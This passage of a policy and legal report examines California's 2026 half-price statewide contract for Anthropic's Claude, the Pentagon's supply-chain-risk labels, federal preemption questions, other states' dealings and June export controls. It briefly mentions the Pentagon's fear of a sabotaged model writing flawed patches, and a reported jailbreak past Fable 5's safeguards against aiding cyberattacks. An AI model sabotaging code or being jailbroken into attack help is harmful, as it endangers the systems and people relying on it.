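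They also don't mention Anthropic's usage policy, the source of its dispute with the Pentagon. The policy's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are unlikely to matter for the office work that California described. They might matter for police work, since cities and counties can buy at the discount and many run police or sheriff's departments. The contact address on Orange County's contract belongs to its sheriff's department. A local force that wanted to combine purchased location data on thousands of residents might run into the same surveillance limit that the Pentagon did.

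### Whether rivals competed

CDT invited proposals on December 12, 2025. It extended the schedule several times and revised the technical requirements on February 2. BidPulsar later listed the deadline as March 31, ten weeks after the original one. BidPulsar's *Statewide IT Shared Services for Enterprise GenAI Tools, Services and Productivity Solutions* (2025), which describes the invitation more fully, shows that CDT wanted vendors to offer "prenegotiated discounts" and the best overall security and cost. Every bidder therefore had to offer a price cut, so Anthropic's was not a special favor to the state.

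Rivals could compete, but the state has not announced who did or how it scored them. The California Department of Technology's *CDT Procurement Exchange*, an undated online catalog of AI tools on statewide contracts, counts six suppliers of general-purpose assistants on its opening page but does not name them. They may not all have come through the same invitation. If they did, Anthropic was the first of several winners, and California never had to choose Claude over ChatGPT or Gemini. The catalog also warns departments that a listing is not approval to buy.

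### What the state uses Claude for

Every use the governor's office named on June 29 was already under way. The Department of Motor Vehicles uses Claude in customer service, hoping to shorten waits. The Department of Health Care Services, which runs the country's largest Medicaid program (public health insurance for people with low incomes), uses it in internal work that supports enrollees. KQED's *A Kinder, Gentler DOGE?* also described a ten-month pilot of Claude at the state's tax department, run by the contractor SymSoft Solutions, that aimed to reduce the time staff spend on an average customer inquiry.

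Some of this may go beyond what CDT intended for SITeS, whose contracts it tailored to low-risk office tasks. Unlike an error in a meeting summary, an error in a Medicaid case could delay someone's treatment. A department planning that kind of use might need CDT's review first.

CDT and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services use two Anthropic products, Claude Security and Claude Code, to scan the state's own software for flaws, decide which are urgent and patch them. The Pentagon's fear of a sabotaged model would apply more directly to this than to any of California's other uses. A model that writes patches could introduce a new flaw while fixing an old one, whereas one that only summarizes documents has few ways to damage a computer system. Any AI coding tool can introduce flaws by accident, so it is sensible for a programmer to check each patch. The state has not described how it reviews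 them.

Claude also helps run Engaged California, an online forum where residents discuss public issues. Its pilot, on rebuilding after the Los Angeles wildfires, drew 2,500 comments over six months. The forum's current subject is AI policy and the effect of AI on jobs and the economy, so Anthropic is supplying a tool for a public consultation about its own industry. The state has not explained exactly what Claude does there. If it summarizes comments for officials, someone should compare a sample of the summaries with the original comments.

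Poppy, the state's own assistant, is partly an alternative to buying Claude. The California Department of Technology (CDT) made it available to departments statewide on July 1, two days after Newsom's announcement. CDT's *Poppy* (2026) reports that more than 2,700 employees in over 70 departments used it during the pilot. Employees can choose among several companies' models on a platform the state controls. CDT promoted this as an advantage over "AI deployments that rely on a single vendor", a description that fits a department that buys only Claude seats.

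### Uptake since June

Given, who runs CDT, expected the contract to attract existing users. "A lot of departments are going to switch their usage to this contract," he told Politico, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives California Government a Discount on Claude* (2026). Early sales under the contract could therefore be high even if few additional employees start using Claude. Measuring growth would require knowing how many people used it before June 29, and the state has not published that number either.

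On August 12, the governor's office published *California's latest efficiency wins include access to life-saving heat tools* (2026), which lists the same work in motor vehicles, health care and cyber defense but gives no count of seats, departments or dollars. It does give results for other programs. A hiring pilot cut the time spent screening and interviewing candidates by 75 percent, and 15,000 taxpayers used a new filing tool in its first peak period. Six weeks was perhaps too early for similar figures on the new contract, but the motor vehicle department had been using Claude before the deal and could already have reported whether waits had become shorter. As far as public records show, the state had still released no such figures by early December.

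### How the label figured in the deal

Given told Politico that the supply-chain-risk label "just didn't come up" during the contract negotiations, according to The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026).

The dates make this a little surprising. According to BidPulsar's dates, CDT was still accepting proposals when Hegseth signed the designations on March 3. The listed deadline was one day after Newsom's March order, in which he told an official in Given's department to review new federal labels. Given must have known about Anthropic's label.

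But Given's statement covers only what the two sides discussed, and read that way it is plausible. The designations restricted the Pentagon and its contractors, so a state buying office software had no obvious need to negotiate over them, and Anthropic had good reason not to bring them up. Still, Anthropic was telling the courts that the federal measures could cost it heavily, and a careful buyer considering a contract of several years would normally want to know whether its supplier could absorb the losses. CDT's staff may have checked this without asking Anthropic. Given also had an interest in making the purchase sound routine.

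Some coverage of the deal was accurate about one of Anthropic's two designations but didn't mention the other. The Next Web reported that a federal judge had blocked the Pentagon's designation and left out the Section 4713 designation, which was still in force. Its readers could conclude that the label was gone, though defense contractors were still removing Claude from their Pentagon work. The Washington Examiner's story, Chakraborty's *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (2026), carried a video titled "Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation".

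It is doubtful that the deal came out of Newsom's March order, although The Next Web also called it the first major commercial agreement to do so. CDT was exploring central AI contracts in July 2025, eight months before the order. The vendor certifications that the order called for did not exist yet, since even the recommendations were not due until July 28. Anthropic therefore got a statewide contract without making the promises that Newsom wanted from AI vendors, and the state now has less bargaining power than it did before signing.

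### Why California did it

The simplest explanation is that the state wanted a lower price for something its departments were already buying. Given told Politico that when the state sees that people will use a tool more, it wants to have "negotiated the best possible price for them". The record supports his account, since CDT had planned such contracts well before the dispute with the Pentagon and invited any qualified vendor to apply. Anthropic was also one of several AI suppliers in an earlier group of projects, which KQED reported would cover eight departments and include tools from Microsoft and Google.

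Support for a local company was at least part of the sales pitch. The governor's office described Anthropic as "California-based", and Kate Jensen, the company's head of Americas, spoke of a responsibility to "our home state". But local loyalty is a weak explanation for choosing Anthropic. It might favor Claude over Microsoft's Copilot, but OpenAI and Google are Californian too, and the governor's office boasted that 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state.

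Journalists paid more attention to the contrast with President Trump. The Washington Examiner set Newsom's expansion of Claude against the administration's restrictions on Anthropic. The Next Web connected the deal to the 2028 presidential campaign that many people expect Newsom to run. Semafor's *Gavin Newsom treads the line* (2026) suggested a different political motive, that Newsom was trying not to alienate powerful technology companies and donors while responding to fears about jobs.

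The governor's announcements only partly support the contrast with Trump. In March, his office named Trump in the headline of *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026). The June 29 announcement does not mention Trump, the Pentagon or the label. Newsom may have wanted to keep a purchasing deal out of the fight, or he may have expected reporters to make the comparison, as they did.

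The California Department of Technology named no vendor in its short notice opening the SITeS contracts. The governor's office separately announced a "first-of-its-kind partnership" with Anthropic and quoted one of the company's executives. The purchase looks routine, but politics probably had more to do with the decision to publicize it. Newsom was unlikely to lose support among Democratic voters by making California the one state to publicly celebrate buying from a company that Washington had blacklisted.

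Anthropic had a simpler motive, since it had lost much of the federal market after February. Its $1 offer to federal agencies had been a far larger discount than California's half price. The Next Web called California a prominent public-sector reference, meaning a customer the company can point to when it sells to others. Because Anthropic's business customers were worried about the federal label, that reference may have been worth more to the company than the income from the discounted seats.

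### Criticism and the state's replies

Most published criticism was about AI in government generally rather than the terms of this contract. One concern was jobs. At the CalMatters Ideas Festival in Sacramento, shortly before the deal, Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, argued that AI could help agencies with overstretched staff. A labor leader replied that California had not done enough to stop AI from displacing workers or weakening job protections, as HSJ Chronicle's *Can CA help its workers survive the AI disruption?* reported.

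The California Department of Technology (CDT) says Claude will "support and not replace" public employees. Newsom made the same promise on June 29. He had signed an order in May on preparing for workforce disruption, and his administration launched a website for tracking AI-related job losses the week before the deal. In its 2025 notice, CDT told managers to work with their labor relations staff before introducing AI tools, so that departments meet any duty to notify unions or bargain with them.

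The duty to bargain is the most useful of these to a worker, because a union can try to enforce it. The promise not to replace anyone is vaguer, since a department could keep every current employee, leave vacancies unfilled because Claude had reduced the workload, and still claim to have kept its word. The state has announced no staffing guarantee as part of the deal. The tracker can't prevent job losses, though it may help show them after they happen.

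There is also little evidence that AI assistants improve public services. Smart Cities Dive's report on the deal cited a survey in which fewer than 2 percent of public-sector leaders were deploying AI across departments. It also quoted the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, which had found "limited publicly available documentation" of the results local governments get from the AI permit systems they buy. Claude is a different product, but public documentation of its results in California is similarly limited.

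The state has mainly replied that it will use AI cautiously, which is reasonable but isn't evidence that AI works. StateScoop reported that the state would judge each deployment case by case and that agencies would remain responsible for accuracy, transparency and privacy. The contract is also optional, which limits the damage if Claude doesn't help, since a department can buy 50 seats, see whether they save any time and stop there. But the free training and developer help make Claude easier to adopt, and once a department has built its routines around one company's product, leaving gets expensive, particularly if the discount ends with the contract.

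## Whether a federal label can reach a state's purchases

Neither federal designation can stop an ordinary state office from using Claude. The designations govern what the Pentagon buys and what its contractors use on Pentagon work, so they cover a state agency only if it works for the Pentagon or uses the Pentagon's computers. No court has ruled on California's deal, so how the law applies to it is mostly an inference from federal rules and older cases about other purchases.

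### What the designations cover

Section 3252 covers the Pentagon's national security systems. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that nothing in it lets the secretary keep a company from serving other government agencies. Lin was referring to federal agencies, but a state office has even less to do with the Pentagon's systems.

The Section 4713 designation, which is still in force, covers more products than the other designation but still applies only to federal purchases. In its petition to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) quoted Hegseth's notice, which applies to all the company's products that are a "covered article" or part of a "covered procurement". Those terms describe technology that a federal agency buys, directly or through contractors. Judge Katsas upheld the designation on the same basis. The risk he described, as quoted in Bot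 Mutiny, came from the use of Claude in "the Department's information systems, by the Department or its contractors".

His ruling widened the meaning of supply-chain risk. According to CCIA, the majority read "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", so a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, would have limited the law to "nefarious actors" who use deception. The wider definition makes it easier for a federal agency to label a supplier, but the label still governs only that agency's purchases. If the US Department of Health and Human Services made its own finding against Anthropic, California's health department could keep buying Claude.

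Only Hegseth's February 27 post, which told the military's contractors and partners to stop all business with Anthropic, was worded broadly enough to reach the state. California does a good deal of business with the military through its universities and its National Guard, so a literal reader could have applied the ban to the whole state government. This is an inference, and nobody is known to have applied the ban that way. Lin blocked the ban in March, and the government later conceded that no statute supported it.

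### The motor vehicles department

Four parts of California's government show where the limits fall.

| State body | Link to Washington | Federal rule that could apply | May it use Claude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Motor Vehicles | Little, if state money pays | None | Yes |
| Department of Health Care Services | Federal Medicaid money | Grant rule on named Chinese equipment, which does not cover Claude | Yes |
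| University laboratory | Pentagon contract | Section 4713 designation, through the contract | Not on the contract work |
| National Guard | Pentagon networks, equipment and money | Section 4713 designation, through the removal order | Not on Pentagon systems |

The Department of Motor Vehicles is the easy case because no federal rule stops it from buying Claude. It uses Claude in customer service, pays for most of its work with drivers' fees, and does not need a Pentagon contract to do that work.

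The department exchanges data with federal agencies, for example to confirm Social Security numbers, and an agency can set security terms for the data it shares. But the designations contain no such terms, and the Social Security Administration never carried out Trump's ban.

### The health care department

The Department of Health Care Services is a harder case because it receives federal money, which comes with rules the state must accept. The department runs Medi-Cal, California's version of Medicaid, and the federal government pays at least half the cost of most Medi-Cal services.

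One of those rules, 2 CFR 200.216, bars recipients from spending federal grant or loan money on certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. The text as of August 6, 2026, in eCFR's *Prohibition on certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment or services*, names five Chinese companies (Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua) but doesn't mention Anthropic.

The rule also lets Hegseth, as secretary of defense, add companies, but only those he reasonably believes are owned or controlled by a "covered foreign country" or otherwise connected to its government. The law behind the rule defines that country as China. Anthropic doesn't meet that test, and Claude is neither telecommunications equipment nor a surveillance camera.

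Even the federal rule on Huawei equipment is narrow. According to Taft's *Impact of Section 889's Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Equipment Prohibitions*, federal contractors may not use the listed equipment at all, but grant recipients may use it if they don't buy it with federal grant or loan money. So if Congress added Claude to the list, a state could keep using it by paying from its own budget.

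It's unclear how far the rule applies to Medicaid. In *Prohibition on Federal Funding of Certain Telecommunication & Video Surveillance Services* (2020), the HHS Office of Inspector General told the directors of state Medicaid fraud units to comply with it. Those units investigate dishonest providers, and California's belongs to the attorney general. The office did not address the guidance to the departments that run Medicaid. The question doesn't affect Claude, because the rule doesn't cover it.

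The approval process for Medicaid technology is a more realistic source of trouble. The federal government pays up to 90 percent of the cost of building some Medicaid computer systems, and a state must get federal approval before it can claim the higher rates. A federal reviewer who wanted to please the White House could delay a request that included Claude. This is speculation, since no designation or grant rule directs reviewers to do this. After Trump's February order, the federal health department told its own staff that it would disable Claude, but that order never applied to states, and Lin's injunction now bars the department from carrying it out. California could avoid the problem by buying the Claude seats with state money and leaving them out of the request.

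### A university laboratory with a Pentagon contract

The designation does apply to a state institution's work under a Pentagon contract. If a physics laboratory at a University of California campus has a Pentagon contract to develop a sensor, the removal order of early March requires the contracting officer to write the restriction on Anthropic into that contract. The laboratory then can't use Claude to design the sensor, analyze its test data or write its software.

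Although the laboratory is part of a state university, it signed a contract with the Pentagon and has the same obligations as any other defense contractor. California couldn't release it from those obligations by finding the federal label "improper" under Newsom's March order.

The rest of the university can carry on, because the designation restricts only a contractor's Pentagon work. Microsoft's lawyers studied the rule in March and concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

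Keeping the work separate may be awkward. A researcher might spend the morning on the Pentagon's sensor and the afternoon on a National Science Foundation project, using the same laptop and campus account. The university would need to give the sensor team a different AI tool, or none, for the Pentagon project, and make sure nobody pastes the sensor's code into Claude at home.

Many university laboratories get their Pentagon money through grants instead of purchasing contracts. Section 4713 is a purchasing law, so the designation probably doesn't bind a laboratory that has only a grant, although the Pentagon could try to add a similar term to the grant agreement. This is also an inference from the statute, so a cautious university would ask its grant officer.

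Lin observed that the Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its contractors, so it could also have enforced Hegseth's wider ban informally, by "quietly declining" to sign future contracts with companies that ignored it. A university that bought Claude for the whole campus could in theory lose Pentagon work the same way and would have trouble proving why.

### The National Guard

The California National Guard serves both the state and the federal government. The governor normally commands it and can send it to fight wildfires. It is also a reserve of the US Army and Air Force, and the President can call its members into federal service. In June 2025, Trump called up about 4,000 of them for deployment in Los Angeles, over Newsom's objection.

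Whether a Guard member can use Claude depends mainly on whose computer they are using. The removal order covers every Pentagon network, and Guard units do much of their work on Army and Air Force networks. A planner on one of those networks can't use Claude, even when the job is moving fire crews for the governor. If a higher court revived the Section 3252 designation, the designation would add a second restriction on systems for commanding troops and operating weapons.

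The California Military Department, the state agency that runs the Guard, also has civilian staff who do state-funded work. It could presumably buy Claude for an office that schedules building repairs, if the office uses the state's own computers. The Pentagon pays for some of the department's activities through agreements with the state, and those agreements could include a restriction. The designations don't mention the Guard, so its lawyers would have to check each system separately. Half-price Claude seats probably don't justify that review for most of the Guard's work.

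### When federal law overrides a state's purchase

If the federal government tried to stop the motor vehicles department from using Claude, it would probably argue preemption, which requires a valid federal law that conflicts with the state's action. Courts find a conflict when Congress has expressly displaced state law, when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state is obstructing what Congress set out to do. None of these applies to the department's purchase. Congress hasn't told states which AI to buy, and the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems even if the department uses it to answer questions about license renewals.

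A state also has more freedom when it buys than when it regulates. The leading case is *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993), usually called *Boston Harbor*. A Massachusetts agency cleaning up the harbor required its contractors to follow a labor agreement negotiated with construction unions. Nonunion builders argued that federal labor law preempted the requirement. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the agency because it was managing its own project, as a private owner could, rather than setting labor policy for the state.

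By inference, the Claude deal is well protected under *Boston Harbor*, because California acted as a large company might when it sought office software, invited bids and got a discount. In a related argument about Newsom's March order, the law firm Ropes & Gray suggested that California may shield its AI requirements from preemption by imposing them through purchasing instead of general regulation.

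The protection has limits. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had violated federal labor law three times within five years. The Supreme Court held that federal labor law preempted the ban because Wisconsin was using its purchases to punish lawbreakers, and Congress had left punishment to the federal labor board.

*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) involved national policy toward another country. Massachusetts passed a law restricting state purchases from companies that did business in Burma. Three months later, Congress passed its own sanctions and gave the President control over how much pressure to put on Burma's government. The Supreme Court struck down the state law because it interfered with that control.

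*Crosby* is the case a federal lawyer would most want to use against California, because it also involved a state's purchases and a national security policy. The lawyer could argue that California undermines the Pentagon's label by publicly buying from Anthropic, but the argument would be weak. Massachusetts lost because Congress had passed a law on the same subject that called for a single national policy. Section 4713 lets each federal agency decide what to buy for itself, so Congress apparently didn't expect even the federal government to act as one buyer. Massachusetts and Wisconsin were also refusing to buy from companies to change how they behaved, while California is buying a product and penalizing nobody.

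Newsom's March order is more open to a preemption challenge than the purchase is. Akin Gump (2026), in *Executive Order N-5-26*, wrote that the state's review of federal labels "arguably raises questions about federal preemption" and noted that Newsom did not say how California would answer such a challenge. Ropes & Gray thought the review could become a "flashpoint" and described it as a power to override federal designations, which overstates what it does. The state can tell its departments that they may buy from a labeled company, but they could already do that, so federal law has little to preempt.

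The order's plan to bar contractors that lose privacy or civil liberties cases may be easier to challenge, because it resembles Wisconsin's refusal to deal with labor law violators. California could reply that no federal board has the exclusive role over privacy that one has over labor law, and that a buyer has good reason to care how a software company treats residents' data. No court has considered the comparison.

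### Conditions on federal money

Congress can also influence states by attaching conditions to federal money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law directing the transportation secretary to withhold five percent of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. South Dakota, which allowed 19-year-olds to buy weak beer, had challenged the law. The Court said that such conditions must serve the general welfare, be clear, relate to the purpose of the spending and not require states to violate the Constitution. It also warned that a financial threat could be large enough to amount to compulsion.

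The Court found such a threat in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress had expanded Medicaid to more low-income adults, and a state that refused to join risked losing all its existing Medicaid money. Seven justices found that threat unconstitutional.

Together these cases suggest how Congress could reach the Claude deal. It could add AI products to the grant rule that now covers Huawei, so that states couldn't buy them with federal money. Courts would probably uphold that condition because it would be clear and limited. They would probably strike down a law that took away California's Medicaid money because its motor vehicles department used Claude, since the threatened loss would be enormous and the condition would have little apparent connection to health care.

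The President has less power to act without Congress. In a case brought by San Francisco, the Ninth Circuit held in 2018 that Trump could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies unless Congress had authorized it. That decision binds federal trial courts in California.

On May 29, 2026, the White House budget office and 41 other agencies and departments published a draft revision of the general grant rules that would give the administration more control over grants. *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) summarizes the draft, which would let an agency end a grant whenever it decided that doing so was in the agency's interest, including when the grant did not serve "the national interest". Senior political appointees would check that new discretionary awards, where applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's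 policy priorities". The budget office proposed to finish the rule by October 1.

None of the changes in that summary concerns AI suppliers, but an official could use a clause this loose to threaten a state that bought from a company the President disliked. The official might end a grant for modernizing a state website, citing the national interest without mentioning Claude. This is an inference about how someone could use the rule, and California would have good arguments in reply. The draft permits termination only as far as the law allows, and a state could say that "the national interest" gave it no clear warning about software purchases, as *Dole* requires. If Lin's injunction bound the agency, Anthropic might also go back to her, because she granted it partly to guard against further retaliation.

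Medicaid funding is safer than most grants because Congress set the formula for federal payments in law, so an agency can't end them just because its priorities have changed. Discretionary grants that states and universities compete for are more vulnerable.

### Federal action against state AI policy

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. According to Ropes & Gray, the order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to sue states and required the commerce secretary to identify state laws for possible federal action. It also indicated that states with AI laws deemed burdensome could lose some federal money, including broadband grants.

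The order targets state laws that regulate AI companies, and a contract for office software isn't such a law. An executive order also can't preempt a state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that a federal statute or the Constitution does.

The administration has said it wants to leave state purchasing alone. On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a plan to override state AI laws it considers unduly burdensome. The plan would preserve state authority in several areas, including "state government procurement and use of AI". Newsom signed his order ten days later, and Ropes & Gray thought he had designed it to fit that exception. The plan isn't binding, and the White House could change its mind. Still, a Justice Department lawyer who challenged California's purchase would have to explain why the administration had recommended leaving such decisions to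 the states.

Congress hasn't passed the necessary law either. By spring 2026, it had removed provisions preempting state AI laws from two major bills, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act and the annual defense authorization act, after states and others objected. A later bill that followed the White House plan would also leave state purchasing alone.

A ban on selling Claude to anyone in the United States could reach state purchases, because it would regulate the company instead of telling states what to buy. The Commerce Department imposed such a ban on Kaspersky in 2024, cutting off new sales and updates to states and cities, which the 2017 federal ban had not covered. But the department used a power over technology from foreign adversaries, which wouldn't fit a company in San Francisco. The administration would probably need a new law from Congress to do the same to Anthropic.

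Public reports show no federal action against California's deal by early December 2026, such as a lawsuit, withheld money or a request that the state cancel it. *Newsom's office touts Anthropic 'partnership,' 50% discount on Claude AI* (Nitzberg, 2026) appeared on Fox Business the day Newsom announced the deal, so federal officials have had more than five months to object. They may not have wanted to fight over it, and they would also have had trouble finding a law to cite.

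## How other states and the rest of Washington treated Anthropic

California was one of several states working with Anthropic in 2026. Maryland had made an agreement with the company before the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, and Republican-led Texas joined one of its programs three months after the label. Federal civilian agencies could order Claude again from April, and in October the federal government's main purchasing agency negotiated a discount that states could also use. The Pentagon kept its label throughout. It was mostly alone in treating Anthropic harshly, although for 18 days in June the Commerce Department treated the company more harshly than the Pentagon had.

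### Maryland's earlier agreement

Maryland Governor Wes Moore, a Democrat, announced a partnership with Anthropic in November 2025, more than three months before the label. Maryland planned to use Claude for more sensitive work than the office tasks California's contracts cover. According to Axios' *Maryland taps AI for housing and government benefits* (2025), Claude would power chatbots that help residents apply for food aid, Medicaid and cash assistance. Caseworkers would also use it to verify eligibility and look up policy in complicated cases, where a wrong answer could lead to a family losing its benefits.

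Maryland had already launched a bilingual chatbot built on a Claude model in June 2025, for a program that gives families money for children's food in the summer. In *Maryland Governor Wes Moore Announces Landmark AI Partnership*, the Governor's Office credited the chatbot with reducing calls while more than 600,000 residents received the benefit. That number appears to count everyone in the program, so it doesn't show how many people the chatbot helped. The November agreement added engineers from Percepta, a company that builds AI systems for large organizations, to speed up housing permits. The Rockefeller Foundation helped fund the work.

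Maryland signed its agreement with Anthropic before the federal label existed, so signing doesn't show that the state rejected the Pentagon's view. Maryland apparently kept the agreement after the label was issued, which is more informative. In late June 2026, StateScoop compared California's deal to Maryland's and mentioned no change to the Maryland agreement. In July, the Maryland Governor's Office website still carried an announcement listing the partnership among the state's uses of AI, though the announcement may predate the label.

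### Texas and the cyber defense program

On June 11, 2026, Anthropic launched a program to help state, local, tribal and territorial governments find and fix weaknesses in their computer systems. California and Texas were the first states to join. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reported that the company committed up to $15 million in credits for using Claude. A smaller government can apply for up to $100,000, and the full $15 million would cover 150 awards of that size. Anthropic also offered weekly training and support from its technical staff.

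Participants use models that anyone can buy, along with Claude Security and Claude Code. They don't get Mythos, a more powerful model that Anthropic was sharing with selected organizations through a separate program, Project Glasswing. Anthropic claimed that one state's security team had used its products to find more than 40 vulnerabilities within hours, but it did not name the state or say how serious the vulnerabilities were.

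In both states, officials whose jobs include judging threats to state networks sent Anthropic statements of support. California's came from Vitaliy Panych, the state's chief information security officer, who praised working with "frontier AI developers" as the way to stay ahead of attackers. Newsom's March order requires Panych to review new federal supply-chain-risk labels. If he has to review a new one on Anthropic, the Pentagon could reasonably object that he has already endorsed a program with the company.

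The Texas statement came from TJ White, a retired vice admiral who heads the Texas Cyber Command, the state's cybersecurity agency. White said the partnership would build "the agility needed to outpace emerging threats". In January, Governor Greg Abbott had expanded a list of technologies that Texas bans from government use and given the agency the task of identifying further threats to the state's networks, StateScoop reported. The agency's job therefore included looking out for dangerous suppliers when it chose to work with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply-chain risk.

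Free credits are weaker evidence of trust than a purchase, and Texas has not announced a statewide contract like California's. Texas also had practical reasons to accept help, because the Trump administration had cut federal money and programs that states relied on for cybersecurity. Still, using a model to find flaws exposes exactly where a system is weak, and Texas would hardly have allowed that if it feared that Anthropic might sabotage its customers.

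Texas also worked with the White House on a six-month pilot to protect the state's water utilities. The administration started the pilot in August, and the Texas Cyber Command was in charge of carrying it out. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) named 13 companies providing services, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic was not on the list, but neither was OpenAI, so Anthropic's absence may have had nothing to do with the label.

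No state is publicly known to have barred or dropped Claude because of the label. A cautious purchasing officer could have chosen another product without it being reported, since such decisions rarely make the news. But states usually announce bans on technology suppliers, and they have banned quite a few.

### How states handled suppliers they distrusted

Maryland is a useful comparison because it has used its own power to ban suppliers. On December 6, 2022, under Moore's Republican predecessor, Larry Hogan, the state's chief information security officer issued an emergency directive requiring agencies to remove several Chinese and Russian products from state networks, including TikTok and products from Huawei and Kaspersky.

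Abbott banned TikTok from Texas government devices the next day. Texas then published a longer list of prohibited technologies that also included Huawei and Kaspersky, and in January 2025 Abbott added DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose chatbot had just become popular. New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from their government devices within two weeks.

States did not always wait for Washington in these cases. The federal government had acted years earlier against Kaspersky and Huawei, but Maryland and Texas banned TikTok from state devices before Congress banned it from federal ones at the end of December 2022. Texas also acted against DeepSeek when there was no government-wide federal ban. A state that thought Anthropic was dangerous could have acted without waiting for the Pentagon, and after March it could also have cited the federal label.

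State law can also copy a federal list automatically, so that a state bars a supplier as soon as Washington names it. Whether such a law would catch Anthropic depends on which list it copies:

- **The 2019 defense law behind the Huawei ban.** Its list is limited to companies tied to China.
- **The Federal Communications Commission's "Covered List".** It covers communications equipment and services that federal security bodies consider an unacceptable risk, and it includes Kaspersky's software. A Pentagon finding about what the military buys doesn't by itself put Claude there.
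- **A list based on nationality.** Some bans apply to companies that China, Russia or another named country owns or controls. Anthropic is American.
- **Any company that a federal agency has excluded.** A state law worded this broadly could catch Anthropic, because the Section 4713 designation excludes it from Pentagon purchases.

A law of the last kind would be a bad one. It would ban a county library's chatbot because of a decision about military systems, even while most federal agencies could still buy the same product. No state is known to have applied such a law to Anthropic. A state legislature that wants to use federal expertise would do better to copy lists whose stated reasons are relevant to its own offices.

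### Civilian agencies return to Claude

GSA, the main federal purchasing agency, quickly obeyed Trump's February order. Its administrator, Edward Forst, said that GSA "stands with the President in rejecting attempts to politicize" national security work. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran its purchasing arm, announced that the $1 offer for Claude was over, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

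On April 3, eight days after Judge Lin's injunction, GSA withdrew its February announcement and returned Anthropic to its catalog. It also said it would offer Claude models in its staff chatbot. GSA attributed the change entirely to the injunction, so the reversal doesn't show whether its officials had changed their minds about Anthropic.

Other officials approached Anthropic by choice. The company had just built Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic limited it to around 40 organizations. By mid-April, the White House was discussing how to use it in government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). On April 17, Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, whose department had dropped Claude in the first week of March. Both sides called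 the meeting productive.

Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the National Security Agency was using Mythos. Only one of the sources said that use was spreading within the Pentagon. Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) could not immediately verify the report. If it is right, part of the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's best model while the department's lawyers were arguing that the company's products threatened national security.

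One defense of the Pentagon is that it might be sensible to trust Anthropic for scanning code but not for targeting analysis. An agency that scans its own code with Mythos can check each flaw the model reports, whereas a commander can't easily check a targeting analysis during an operation. But the Section 4713 designation doesn't distinguish between these uses.

The rest of the department was moving to other suppliers. On May 1 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their systems on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

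### The June export controls

The Commerce Department took the harshest federal action of the summer. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the day after the cyber defense program began, Anthropic received an order barring any foreign national from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

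The order was an export control, a type of rule that usually stops companies from sending sensitive goods abroad. Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". The order therefore covered foreign nationals in California as well as overseas, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, the company switched both models off for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

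Most of what is public about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the matter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the letter gave no details. It understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and said it turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling a model over a problem this narrow would stop the whole industry from releasing new models if the same standard applied to everyone.

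That argument is persuasive if the demonstration was as minor as Anthropic claimed. But Anthropic also conceded that nobody can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone will probably get past all of Fable's safeguards eventually. Given that, an official could reasonably want to slow the release of a powerful hacking tool. The order was a clumsy way to do it because it was based on nationality, and an American criminal can use a jailbreak as well as a foreign one.

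On June 26 the government let some "trusted" domestic organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely. He cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that controlled technology ends up with the wrong people, in the notice quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). The two explanations differ, and neither makes clear what had changed in the models.

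Newsom announced California's half-price deal for state departments on June 29, one day before the controls ended. At the time, no customer could fully use Anthropic's best models. The older Claude models still worked, so the order did not affect the purchase. But any state employee who had been using Fable 5 lost access to it on June 12, along with everyone else.

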